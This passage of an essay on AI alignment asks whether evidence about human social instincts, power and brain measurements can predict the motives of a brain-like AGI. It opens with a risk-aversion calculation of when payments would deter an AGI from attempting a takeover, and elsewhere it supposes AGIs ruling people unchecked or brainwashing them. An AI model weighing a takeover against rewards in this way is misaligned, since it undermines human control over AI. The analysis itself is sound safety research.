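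The reader had in mind a standard formula from economics, in which the value of x dollars is 1 − e^(−ax) and a measures risk aversion. The value never exceeds 1, however much money the AGI gets, so a takeover that succeeds with probability p and otherwise gains nothing is worth at most p. If people keep their promise to pay x dollars with probability q, cooperating is worth q(1 − e^(−ax)). With a = 1, a guaranteed payment of about $2.30 would be enough to deter the AGI from a takeover with a 90% chance of success.

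But cooperating can never be worth more than q, so no payment is large enough unless q is greater than p, as the reader acknowledged. An AGI that was 99.9% sure of winning and only 99% sure that people would keep their word would take over. Risk aversion could therefore be a useful safeguard while an AGI was moderately powerful, but it would fail in the extreme case that worries the pessimist.

### What power does to people

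Psychologists have tested whether people stay honest when nobody can catch them. In one common experiment, participants roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting a higher number. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This supports the optimist, but the sums were small and the participants had spent their lives in places where liars often get caught. A short experiment can't show whether they would stay honest after a century without that risk.

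Experiments on power have had mixed results. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just written about a time when they had power over someone became worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. In 2016 a project at about 20 universities repeated one of their experiments with far more participants and found almost no effect. In Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment at Stanford in 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but archive records later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be harsh. When Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

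In experiments published in 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave participants real power over other people's pay. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at their followers' expense. This is better evidence than experiments in which people write about power for a few minutes, but the leaders controlled only small sums for a short time.

Historical cases involve far greater power but have no control groups. Byrnes's optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist could name many tyrants, but most of them fought their way to the top, so they may have been ruthless before they had any power.

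Leopold II of Belgium had the same instincts in both countries he ruled, but far more power in one of them. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch, restrained by a parliament and a press. In the Congo Free State, which he ruled as his private property from 1885 to 1908, his agents used hostage-taking and mutilation to force people to collect rubber, and huge numbers died. The Congolese may also have been outside his moral circle, since he never visited the Congo and he and his agents were racists. An AGI could both have unchecked power over the people it governed and see them as outside its moral circle.

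Parents are a more hopeful example. A baby cannot punish its mother or damage her reputation, and she is often alone with it, yet most mothers treat their babies well. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) uses caregiving as a model for AI that has become more capable than people. Drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work, it describes a good caregiver as someone who supports another person's growing independence. But evolution shaped parents' feelings for small children in particular, and someone who is kind to a baby can still be a tyrant to adults.

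Herd and colleagues suggest that most humans, given nearly unlimited power, would probably make other people much better off and prevent disasters such as nuclear war. They qualify this with "arguably", and one of Jilk's co-authors on the 2017 proposal has since become more doubtful, because people behave well partly because of the society around them. No human has fully tested the claim, since even dictators need obedient soldiers, tax collectors and loyal guards. An AGI that could fill all these jobs with copies of itself would have a kind of power that no human ruler has had.

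## Whether the human range is any guide

Byrnes describes an easy way and a hard way to argue that an AGI with human-like social instincts would be safe. The easy way is to show that the AGI is like humans in every respect, so that everything we know about people applies to it. The hard way is to work out how innate drives combine with life experience to produce human morality, and use that knowledge to design an AGI whose character we like. Byrnes thinks only the hard way will be available, and that it would take a textbook that nobody has written yet.

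His reasoning has three steps:

1. Human behaviour shows directly how a mind will behave only if that mind is inside the human range in every respect that matters.
2. A brain-like AGI will be outside the human range in some such respect.
3. The case for its safety must therefore rest on an understanding of how drives and experience produce motives.

"Human range" means the joint range here, so a design can be outside it even if each of its traits is common in people.

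Apart from differences in intelligence, Byrnes gives two reasons for step 2. An AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and neuroscientists are unlikely to work out every circuit behind human social instincts. He suggests a more realistic hope is to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of people's social intuitions and behaviour. But an AGI with that 20% would not necessarily be 80% as safe as a person. If the missing circuits included the ones behind shame, it might seem normal until it met a temptation that people resist out of shame.

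Even if a brain-like AGI's motives were certain to fall within the human range, that would be less reassuring than it sounds, because the range includes murderers and tyrants. If developers knew only that their AGI had the motives of a randomly chosen adult, there would be about a 1 in 80 chance that it was a psychopath, in which case every copy of it would be one too.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and mechanism

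Evidence from people can support a prediction in different ways. Interpolation means predicting a case that lies among observed cases. Extrapolation means extending a pattern beyond them. Arguing from mechanism means inferring an outcome from its causes, so it can sometimes apply to cases that look nothing like the observed ones.

Extrapolating from known examples can lead to a different conclusion than reasoning from the mechanism, as flight shows. The heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms and struggle to take off, so anyone who extrapolated from birds would conclude that nothing much heavier could fly. Lift, however, is proportional to wing area times the square of speed. If a bird were s times as long, with the same proportions, it would weigh s³ times as much but have only s² times the wing area, so it would have to fly √s times as fast to stay up. A bird 100 times as long would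 have to fly ten times as fast, which is too much for muscles but not for engines.

For minds, extrapolation can go wrong even when each trait is ordinary. Suppose that some outcome, such as how cautious people are, depends on two traits in a straight-line way. Statisticians can then calculate how uncertain the predicted average is for people at a Mahalanobis distance D from the average person:

σ√(1/n + D²/(n − 1))

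Here n is the number of people in the study, and σ is the typical spread of individuals around the prediction. If two traits have a correlation of 0.8, a mind that is two standard deviations high on one and two low on the other has a D² of 40. A study of 1,000 people would give an uncertainty of 0.2σ, and a study of 100,000 would give 0.02σ. The prediction would look extremely precise, although perhaps no human has ever had that combination. But the calculation assumes that the straight line continues into the region with no data, and ordinary people provide very little evidence about whether it does.

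An extreme case shows why. Psychologists score people from 0 to 10 on planning, worry and caution, and find that everybody's planning score equals their worry score. Two formulas fit all the results equally well:

caution = planning × worry / 10

caution = planning² / 10

Two formulas for caution, one based on planning alone and one requiring both planning and worry, give the same score of 6.4 for people who score 8 on both traits. For an AGI that scores 8 on planning but has no worry, the first formula still gives 6.4, while the second gives zero. Testing more people with matching scores would not show which formula is right, but testing even one person whose two scores differ might.

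### Which differences matter

Many differences between an AGI and a person would have no effect on its motives. People born blind have the same variety of characters as everyone else, so a lack of cameras probably would not by itself make an AGI less kind. The edge of the human range also has no special significance. It would be strange if a mind's character changed completely because it had 5% more neurons than the largest human brain. If an effect varies smoothly across people, it is reasonable to extrapolate it a short way beyond the human range.

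A difference can also affect one kind of behaviour and not another. An AGI that never slept but had a copy of the human visual system would presumably see the same optical illusions as people, even if the lack of sleep affected its memory. It is therefore better to ask whether humans are a guide to a particular behaviour, given a particular difference, than whether they are a guide to an AGI in general, which is too vague.

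Step 2 has the opposite weakness, because it is too easy to satisfy. Yuri Gagarin left the human range in April 1961, when he became the first person to travel in space, but people could predict that he would want to come home without a new theory of motivation. If any difference counts as leaving the human range, step 2 is certainly true, but step 1 is false. Step 1 is plausible if only differences that affect motives count, but then anyone who asserts step 2 has to name such a difference and give evidence that it affects motives.

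Byrnes can do this for several differences. The Romanian adoptions show that an abnormal childhood can have lasting effects on social behaviour, and an AGI's childhood would be stranger than the adoptees'. So step 2 is probably true of most designs, even in the demanding sense. But knowing which differences affect motives takes some knowledge of how motives arise, so the easy argument relies a little on the hard one. A modest amount of that knowledge, well short of Byrnes's textbook, could also show that a given difference was harmless.

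### How close to humans a brain-like AGI would be

Yudkowsky warns against reading human traits into other minds. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares consider the prediction that AIs will turn on people because they resent working without pay. They reply that a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry that makes people vengeful.

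Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that a machine without human feelings must work badly. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, and suggested that machines lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn in a move he called "wonderful and extremely human", and the next year it beat him in a match. Losing the love of chess would cripple a rising young player, but Deep Blue never had that love or depended on it. They compare this to a robot arm, which works without blood.

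The comparison fits a brain-like AGI less well. Deep Blue didn't need to love chess because it chose its moves in a completely different way from people. A brain-like AGI would learn and plan much as people do, so it might need many of the same things, just as an arm grown from human muscle would need blood. The more closely a design follows the brain, the more useful evidence from people should be.

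Jilk and colleagues argued in their 2017 paper that comparison with humans is "appropriate and crucial" for brain-like AGI, but not for other kinds. They also suggested that the drives that make people seek each other's company may be essential for developing intelligence at all. If so, an AGI with no social drives might never become clever enough to be dangerous. Byrnes can point to competent people with weak or unusual social drives, but probably none of them lacks such drives altogether, so these examples do not refute the suggestion.

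Jilk has remained hopeful. A later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, recommends building an AGI that is like the brain throughout, not just in how it perceives, and raising it much like a human child. Jilk thinks this would make the AGI much more likely to share human interests.

Seth Herd, who wrote the 2017 paper with Jilk, has moved away from its conclusions. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), Herd still endorses much of the earlier paper's logic but gives two reasons why the approach isn't enough. An AGI will probably lack human social instincts, because those are so hard to reverse-engineer. Even with them, it would not have human society to keep it in check. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise observe that social norms and institutions do not constrain today's AI systems.

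It is hard to say which way a change of society would push an AGI. Herd thinks that some instigators of genocide and slavery are psychopathic, but that many ordinary people join in because they persuade themselves that the victims are not really human, or because their own families would suffer if they refused. An AGI with no family would not face that last pressure, but it might also escape the disapproval that keeps many people decent.

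Herd nevertheless wants the public to think of AI as somewhat human, because humans are competent, determined, deceptive and sometimes very dangerous. This is more consistent than it looks, because the human example supports warnings better than reassurance. One dangerous person shows that a mind of roughly human design can be dangerous, but a billion kind people cannot show that every such mind will be kind. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* makes a similar point about the trillion-bit minds. Each one is another chance for a claim about all of them to be false, and another chance for a claim that at least one of them has some property to be true.

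Other researchers think AGI will resemble us whether or not anyone copies the brain. Goertzel argues in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that people will build "mind children" that start with some version of human values, rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that AI systems will occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, as humans do, partly because they learn from human writing.

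Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about neuroscience and AI, gives the most specific version of this argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Engineers can partially copy a neural network without seeing inside it, by training a new network to reproduce its outputs. Cannell says that training language models on the internet partially copies human minds in the same way. This is a good reason to expect human quirks in language models, but not in a brain-like AGI, which would not learn by imitation. Cannell also accepts that resemblance alone would not make an AGI safe, since people are dangerous too.

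Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questions whether capable AI systems need to be like animals. Animals evolved as separate individuals, each with a single viewpoint and a struggle to survive. AI systems could be like that but don't have to be. The designers of a brain-like AGI would have chosen to make it learn like an animal, but they would still have to decide, for example, whether it should want to survive or whether its copies should share their memories.

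Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that we should base our expectations of AGI on the intelligence of animals and humans, the only general intelligence we know. But he also expects AGI agents to be alien in important ways, because they won't have kinship ties, won't age and die as animals do, and could easily copy their minds. He uses humans mainly to limit what we hope for. In his view, we cannot expect an AGI to behave better than well-behaved people and trained animals, whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

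An AGI as reliable as a good person could still be far too dangerous to use on a large scale. Someone who makes one disastrous decision in 100 years has a good record by human standards. An AGI that thinks 1,000 times as fast, with the same rate of disasters per decision, would make ten such decisions a year, and a million copies would make ten million.

### Learning the mechanism from people

Human evidence is still useful once a design leaves the human range, although Step 3 could suggest otherwise. Researchers have to learn the mechanism from somewhere, and humans are the only examples of minds that can do science and care about strangers. Pope and the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner have argued that people are therefore an unusually rich source of evidence about how minds come to have values. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022) similarly recommends finding out why we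 trust some people, instead of treating their trustworthiness as a black box.

A critic of Turner and Pope called it naive to rely on empathy, because evolution produced it in animals and no AGI would go through the same evolution. The reply was that people built aeroplanes without having to evolve them. Evolution explains why empathy exists, but an engineer needs to know how a brain produces it, and studying people can help with that even if the engineer is building a very different machine.

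People also differ a great deal in how much they care about others, which one supporter of this research finds encouraging. Choosing the most caring person out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection makes such a difference, the supporter argues, whatever makes people caring can probably go further. This is suggestive, but if caring follows a bell curve, the most caring person in 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the most caring in a million about 4.9, so choosing from a thousand times as many people increases the gain by only about half.

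Human behaviour often fits more than one mechanism. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) sets out disagreements between Byrnes and Cannell, who have similar views of the brain. Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive for status, while Cannell thinks they have a more general drive to keep their options open. Small children discover that their parents' opinions greatly affect what happens to them, so they learn to influence those opinions, much as they learn to control their own limbs.

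Both accounts fit the fact that people care about status, but they have different implications for an AGI. If Byrnes is right, an AGI without the status drive should seek status only when it helps with something else. If Cannell is right, there is no status drive to remove, and any AGI that liked having options would learn to care about its status.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree even about why people like certain scenery. Young children from several countries prefer pictures of savannas with trees, and adults like paintings with water in them. Byrnes suspects that a crude calculation in the brainstem makes some scenes pleasant to look at, because animals that liked good habitats survived. Cannell thinks curiosity is enough to explain these preferences. Byrnes thought you would learn almost nothing from a river outside your window after three years, while Cannell pointed to the changing light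 and weather. Byrnes admits that neither theory makes sharp predictions about which pictures people will hang on their walls. The origins of people's sense of justice are unlikely to be easier to settle.

A mechanism that fits every human could still fail outside the human range. The simple rule for lift works well for birds and slow aircraft, but in the 1940s pilots of fast planes sometimes lost control in steep dives, when the air over their wings approached the speed of sound and behaved in ways no bird had experienced. Similarly, a theory of compassion tested only on people might leave out something that matters only at much greater speed or power.

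Step 3 also leaves out testing the AGI itself. Byrnes thinks developers can get extra evidence by looking inside the system and trying it out in a sealed environment, but he doubts that this would be enough on its own. Tests are most useful for differences that show their effects quickly and least useful for the effects of real power, since developers would have to give the AGI that power to observe them.

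In another discussion, Byrnes defends letting a social-instinct AGI form its own goals, even if nobody can predict them. He argues that nobody knows what the next generation of humans will want either, but most people are content to leave the future to it. A critic replies that this is tolerable with humans only because later generations can usually repair earlier ones' mistakes, whereas a powerful AGI might do something irreversible. People also know far more about their children than about an AGI, because each generation has nearly the same range of traits as the last.

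### No spite, no sleep, ten times the neurons

How useful human evidence is depends on the AGI's design. It is most useful for an AGI that grows up among people and has every human drive except spite. Many people are hardly ever spiteful, and they think, work and form friendships as well as anyone else, so we can expect the AGI to do the same. We can also expect some people to take advantage of it, as they do of people with Williams syndrome.

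Designers would need to understand the mechanism to know whether a mind that had never felt spite would have its compassion intact, and what else they would have to remove. Byrnes attributes revenge to innate social reactions, since people sometimes pursue it even when it wrecks everything else they want. One critic replied that revenge is just planning while angry. If the critic is right, an AGI that took no pleasure in others' suffering could still take revenge, unless its designers removed anger as well.

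If two countries went to war and this AGI regarded everyone in both as a friend, human evidence would not show what it would do, because no person has had the power to end a war alone while hating nobody. A full description of its drives would show which outcomes it found rewarding, but not which plan it would choose, because that would also depend on what it had learned and on what both sides did next. As Minai argues, an agent's behaviour emerges from its interactions with a complicated world, and nobody can anticipate every situation it will meet.

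There is plenty of evidence about people going without sleep, but much of it is misleading as a guide to an AGI that never sleeps. Randy Gardner, a Californian student, stayed awake for 11 days in the winter of 1963–64, and experimenters have often found that people short of sleep become irritable and forgetful. These effects come from needing sleep and not getting it, so a mind that doesn't need sleep may not have them. People are still a good guide to what the AGI would do in its first 16 hours or so, if it is like them in other ways, and natural short sleepers extend that by a few hours.

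After that, the best guide would be an understanding of the learning algorithm. If brains use sleep to sort and store memories, an AGI that skipped this step might gradually lose old knowledge as it learned new things. Someone who understood the algorithm could estimate how quickly this would happen, and developers could check by running the AGI for a month and testing its memory. It would be harder to predict how years without a break would affect its desires. People often feel calmer about a quarrel after a night's sleep. A good theory might explain why, but developers could not use it to predict which quarrels the AGI would have or which of its projects would become obsessions.

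The human range is least useful as a guide to an AGI with ten times as many neurons as a person. The largest healthy adult brains have roughly twice the volume of the smallest, a range of one doubling. Ten times the average is nearly three doublings beyond the largest, so any trend researchers had measured in humans would have to continue for almost three times the range they measured.

Comparing species gives a wider range of brain sizes but no reason to expect smooth change. Cannell describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times as large as our relatives' brains and learns through a childhood about three times as long. With some smaller improvements, this amounts to roughly ten times as much computation, which he thinks was enough to produce language. Someone who had studied only apes would have struggled to predict poetry or law. Cannell regards language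 as a one-off because it made human thought as general as thought can be. Another tenfold increase might therefore bring nothing so dramatic, though there has been only one such jump to learn from.

With Byrnes's theory, researchers can at least investigate how the Thought Assessors would connect the same innate drives to a much larger and stranger set of concepts. If they understood how these predictors learn, they might be able to work out whether the AGI would still recognise a suffering person as someone to help. They could not work out everything it would want, because many of its desires would involve ideas that no human has had, which nobody can list in advance.

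## Keeping design parameters inside measured human ranges

Developers who wanted evidence from people to apply to a brain-like AGI could make it as human as possible in the respects they control. They could give it a human number of simulated neurons, run it at human speed and set each drive to a strength that some person has. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sees an advantage in following human templates, because designers can then draw on human experience to anticipate what might go wrong. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he says he is unnerved by the main alternative, choosing an AGI's goals directly, partly because no agent has ever had motives of that kind.

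Byrnes does not turn this preference into numerical limits, and nobody seems to have published a procedure for doing so. An engineer who treated it like any other specification would probably go through five steps:

1. List the design parameters, such as the number of simulated neurons, the learning rates and the strength of each drive.
2. Find the human quantity that each parameter corresponds to.
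3. Measure how much that quantity varies between people.
4. Set a lower and an upper limit, for example at the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of people.
5. Check whether the settings taken together resemble a combination found in people, for example by calculating D².

Doctors already do something like steps 3 and 4 when they compare a child's weight with a growth chart. Step 2 is harder for a mind than for a body, because many design parameters have no human counterpart that anyone can measure directly.

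| Design parameter | Closest human quantity | What researchers can measure in living people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of simulated neurons | Number of neurons in the brain | Brain volume, which is a rough substitute |
| Large-scale wiring | Bundles of nerve fibres | The size, shape and some other properties of each bundle |
| Learning rate | How fast connections between neurons change | How fast people change their choices in a particular task |
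| Strength of Sympathy Reward | Activity of unidentified cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem | Behaviour and answers to questionnaires |
| Number of exact copies | One | No measurement needed |

The list would also have to include the AGI's circumstances, such as its speed and the society around it. Byrnes worries that these might have to stay human-like for as long as the AGI runs, and doubts this is feasible.

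### What neuroscientists have measured

Neuroscientists know most about the sizes of large parts of the brain. *Brain charts for the human lifespan* (Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2022) combined 123,984 MRI scans from over 100 studies, covering 101,457 people from fetuses halfway through pregnancy to 100-year-olds. The charts cover the brain's main tissues, the thickness and area of the cortex, and the volumes of 34 cortical regions. They give each new scan a centile score, which is the percentage of comparable healthy people with a lower value. Among women with Alzheimer's disease, the median score for grey matter was 14, so half of them had less grey matter than at least 86% of healthy women their age.

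An engineer could take limits on brain size from these charts, but would first have to choose an age. The cortex's grey matter reaches its greatest volume at 5.9 years and then shrinks, while white matter, which contains the long-distance wiring, keeps growing until 28.7 years. Differences between people also change with age, and for grey matter are largest at four. Volume is also an imperfect guide to ability, since children keep getting cleverer for years after their grey matter starts to shrink.

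Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) did the same for the brain's wiring in *White matter micro- and macrostructure brain charts for the human lifespan*. They charted 72 pathways from birth to age 100, using scans of 35,120 healthy people from 50 studies. The scans detect how water moves along nerve fibres. For each pathway, an engineer can look up the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its volume, its length and several properties related to how its fibres are organised.

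Even here, the limits depend on the method. Kim and colleagues found that white matter volume peaks at age 34, about five years later than Bethlehem and colleagues estimated. The earlier study's margin of error was only about half a year, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the scans, the participants or the analysis.

A pathway contains a vast number of fibres, and these scans can't show which neurons they connect. Mapping those connections requires imaging brain tissue with an electron microscope. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of one cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The tissue came from one person, so the map can't show how people differ.

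Receptors are the proteins through which neurons respond to chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin. They might correspond to parameters such as how strongly a reward signal affects learning. In *Mapping neurotransmitter systems to the structural and functional organization*, Hansen, Shafiei and colleagues (2022) assembled maps of 19 receptors and related proteins from 1,238 healthy people. Each map required injecting a radioactive tracer. Researchers don't consider it safe to map many receptors in the same person, so a typical study uses only one or two tracers.

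Some of the groups within the total of 1,238 people were therefore small. The map of one opioid receptor came from 204 people, but the map of a histamine receptor came from eight, and the map of one serotonin receptor came from 30 people, all men. Hansen and colleagues averaged the scans in each study and rescaled the results to show which regions had relatively more of each receptor. Their atlas shows where in the cortex a receptor is common, but not how much its level differs between people, or whether people with a lot of one receptor tend to have little of another.

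The hypothalamus is the part of the brain most relevant to an AGI's motives. In *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, Tadross and colleagues (2025) sorted 433,369 cell nuclei into types by which genes were active. They collected 311,964 of the nuclei from eight donors and took the rest from a public dataset with three more donors.

For an engineer who wants to set limits, the sample size is 11, because extra cells from the same donors only describe those donors better. If researchers measure some quantity in n people chosen at random, the chance that the next person falls outside the range they found is

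2 / (n + 1)

If n people have been measured, the chance that one more person falls outside their range is 2/(n + 1), because any of the n + 1 people is equally likely to have the highest value, and likewise the lowest. The chance is one in six with 11 donors and about one in 18,000 with the 35,120 people in the white matter charts.

In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, Byrnes suggests using the atlas to study social behaviour. Tadross and colleagues compared human and mouse cells to learn about obesity, and someone could use a similar method to look for human versions of the cells linked to parenting, aggression or loneliness in animals. This might help locate the social drives, but it would not show how strong they are.

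### The strength of social drives

Nobody has measured the strength of Sympathy Reward, or of any other social drive in Byrnes's theory, in anyone. To measure a drive directly, neuroscientists would need to find the cells responsible, record their activity in many people who were watching others suffer or enjoy themselves, and work out how much reward or punishment resulted. They have not found the cells. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes guesses that the "thinking of a person" signal comes from one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, but claims no particular insight into where it is.

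Finding the cells would not be enough, since a few cells with strong connections could have more effect than many with weak ones. The hypothalamus is also only about the size of an almond, and ordinary brain scans blur its neighbouring groups of cells together.

Even the list of human drives is unfinished. Byrnes suspects that, besides the four rewards in his main theory, separate circuits produce play, loneliness, love, lust and a wish to be feared, among other things. He sees little use for these in a safe AGI. But if everyone has at least a slight urge to play, an AGI without one is outside the human range, and an engineer who kept strictly to that range would have to include the urge.

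### Why learning rates are hard to transfer

Learning rates look more promising, because psychologists estimate them all the time. A common model of learning has people update their expectations by the rule

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

where α is the learning rate. Someone who expects nothing and receives 10 points will expect 1 point next time if α is 0.1, and 5 points if α is 0.5. Psychologists watch a person make a few hundred choices and find the value of α that best fits them.

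In 2022 Maria Eckstein and colleagues tested whether such estimates describe the person or just the task. In their study, 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks in one session. In one, participants used sometimes misleading feedback to learn which flower each of several butterflies preferred. In another, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the better box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which button went with each of several pictures, and the feedback was always accurate.

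Eckstein and colleagues found no evidence that people's learning rates carried over from one task to another, and some changed with age in opposite directions in different tasks. Estimates of how randomly people chose carried over better, but still imperfectly.

This makes sense if people adjust their learning rate to the task. Learning slowly and averaging over many attempts works best when feedback is unreliable but the right answer never changes, but it is too slow to keep up with an answer that keeps changing. An engineer who took the human range from the box task might therefore give an AGI a learning rate far too high for learning about butterflies.

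Byrnes thinks the Steering Subsystem changes the learning rates of the brain's predictors from moment to moment, so there may be no single rate to copy. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about a pop star, your attention jumps to the spider and the predictors learn from what you are then looking at, so you become nervous of spiders and not of the pop star. To reproduce this, a designer would have to copy the rule that changes the rates, because keeping them within a range would not have the same effect.

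Unreliable measurements also make limits too wide, because measurement error adds to the spread of the estimates. If half the variance in a set of estimates is error, their standard deviation is about 1.4 times the true one. If the estimates also follow a bell curve, limits meant to enclose the middle 95% of people would enclose 99.4%, and some settings more extreme than those of 99% of people would pass as ordinary.

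### Working backwards from personality

Byrnes hopes to infer the strengths of the drives from how people behave, since nobody can yet measure them in the brain. He thinks personalities differ largely because people's innate social drives and reactions differ in strength. In the 2026 *Notes*, he compares the adjustable settings in a person's genes to an AGI's source code, and the adult's character to the trained system. A theory of how such settings shape character would help programmers choose ones that produce, for example, an AGI that respects people's wishes.

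His essay *Heritability* (2025) gives a reason to think this could work. By adulthood, people have had about 200,000 hours of experience. They have all tried being dishonest, antisocial or vain, and have kept doing whatever they found rewarding. A personality questionnaire about such habits should therefore reveal something about a person's drives. Adoption studies support this, because siblings raised apart usually turn out about as similar as siblings raised together. If ordinary differences between homes strongly shaped character, the siblings raised together would be more alike.

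But the argument covers only behaviour that everyone has had a chance to try. Byrnes gives the example of Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana. People who grow up there are much more likely than other Americans to live there as adults, mainly because most other Americans have never heard of it. Similarly, hardly anyone has tried unlimited power, so questionnaires can't show how rewarding most people would find it.

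Adoption studies also compare fairly ordinary homes. Byrnes points out that they give no direct evidence about upbringings absent from the data, and an AGI's childhood would be one of those. Even if psychologists worked out which drive strengths lead to kindness in people from ordinary homes, the same strengths might not lead to kindness in a system raised on video.

Different drives can also produce the same habit. Two people might both give generously to charity, one out of sympathy and the other to be admired. Checking whether they still give anonymously might not tell a psychologist which is which, because on Byrnes's theory Approval Reward grows into pride, which can motivate people in private too. Designers would need to know which drive was behind the giving, because an AGI with the first person's drives might force pleasure on people, while one with the second person's might brainwash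 them.

Byrnes lists the project among his "extremely hard problems". He describes personality research as a large amount of disparate data and contradictory theories, and his own ideas about social drives as somewhat vague and incomplete. Psychiatric labels may not help much either. He suspects, for instance, that clinicians diagnose antisocial personality disorder in two quite different groups of people. He thinks he has a chance of success, but a note he added in September 2026 says he had worked on it and hadn't got very far.

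If he succeeds, programmers will still need to convert the answer into code. Psychologists might find that someone's Sympathy Reward is one standard deviation above average, but a reward function needs an actual number. The programmers could look for that number by training several systems with different settings, giving them tests that people have also taken, and seeing which settings give results like a person's.

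### Why separate limits are not enough

Suppose that all this measuring succeeds, and engineers know the range that contains the middle 95% of people for each of 50 independent traits. The share of people who are inside the range on every trait is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. The average person is outside the limits on two or three traits. A rule that an AGI must be within the middle 95% on everything would therefore reject about 92% of humanity.

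The same rule would accept designs that resemble nobody. An AGI between the 90th and 97.5th percentiles on all 50 traits would pass every test. Only 7.5% of people are in that band for any one trait, so the share in it for all 50 is 0.075⁵⁰, or about one in 10⁵⁶, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever been born.

Wider limits would exclude fewer people but let in even stranger combinations. For 95% of people to pass all 50 tests, each range would have to cover 99.9% of people, which means extending it from 2 to about 3.3 standard deviations on either side of the average.

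Real traits are correlated. If they follow a joint bell curve, correlations can only raise the share of people who fall within every limit, to somewhere between 8% and 95%. But correlations also make some combinations of extreme values rare, such as being very tall and very light, so a larger part of what the limits allow would be unlike any human.

This is why the procedure needs its last step. Bethlehem and colleagues show that this step is feasible for a few brain measurements. They combined each person's centile scores into a version of D that measures how unusual the whole set is. People with psychiatric or neurological diagnoses tended to score higher than healthy people at every stage of life, and schizophrenia ranked third, behind Alzheimer's disease and the milder impairment that often precedes it.

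Correlations between traits would be much harder to estimate for an AGI's design parameters. Fifty traits form 1,225 pairs, and to estimate the correlation for each pair, researchers must measure both traits in the same people. For most pairs of receptors, they can't do this because of the limit on how much radioactive tracer a person can safely be given. Researchers could measure brain size, personality and performance in learning tasks in the same volunteers, but they could not measure the cells of the hypothalamus until the volunteers had died.

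Setting every parameter to the human average would avoid the edges of the measured ranges, but it would also produce a combination that no human has. With 50 independent traits that follow bell curves, D² (the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average) has a mean of 50, and 95% of people fall between about 32 and 71, while a design that is average on everything has a D² of zero.

The US Air Force encountered this problem around 1950, when it was trying to design cockpits for the average pilot. Gilbert Daniels, a researcher there, compared 4,063 airmen on ten body measurements, counting a man as average on a measurement if he was in the middle 30%. None was average on all ten. The Air Force later adopted adjustable seats and controls.

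### What happens when designers average

A result from simulated neurons suggests that being more average than anyone alive may be harmful. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues took a computer model of a neuron with five kinds of ion channel, the pores that let electric current through a cell's membrane, and randomly varied how much current each kind could carry. They then picked out the versions that fired a single spike at the top of each slow wave of voltage.

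When Golowasch and colleagues built a neuron with the average settings of these versions, it fired three spikes on each wave, which none of the neurons in the average did. They explain that the working combinations occupy a strongly curved region, and the average lies outside it.

The same thing could happen with traits of character. Suppose a person's risk of accidents is their boldness multiplied by their inattention, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone with a boldness of 4 and an inattention of 1 has a risk of 4. So does a timid daydreamer with a boldness of 1 and an inattention of 4. If designers gave an AGI the average of these two people's settings, it would have 2.5 for each trait and a risk of 6.25, which is higher than either person's.

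Averaging is safe if each setting adds its own effect regardless of the others. Byrnes's essay on heritability gives a reason to doubt that personality works this way. Identical twins share all their genes, and so every combination of them. Fraternal twins share about half their genes but only about a quarter of the pairs. If the effects of genes simply add up, fraternal twins should be at least half as similar as identical twins, but if a trait depends on particular pairs of genes, they can be only a quarter as similar. Byrnes thinks such interactions matter a lot for personality. If he is right, a person with an average value for every gene-controlled setting might not have an average personality.

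A second result from the same field at first seems more encouraging for designers. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a simplified, three-cell version of a circuit that controls rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. They tried more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and connection strengths. About 450,000 of these, or 2%, produced a rhythm that matched recordings from real animals on every measure they checked. Some of the matching circuits had almost identical rhythms but very different settings.

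If minds are similar to the simulation, many combinations would give a normal temperament, so an AGI's designers would not have to find the one correct combination. But they could not choose freely, because 98% of the combinations in the simulation failed. The result also makes Byrnes's project harder, since you cannot infer the settings from a personality if very different drives and learning rates can produce it.

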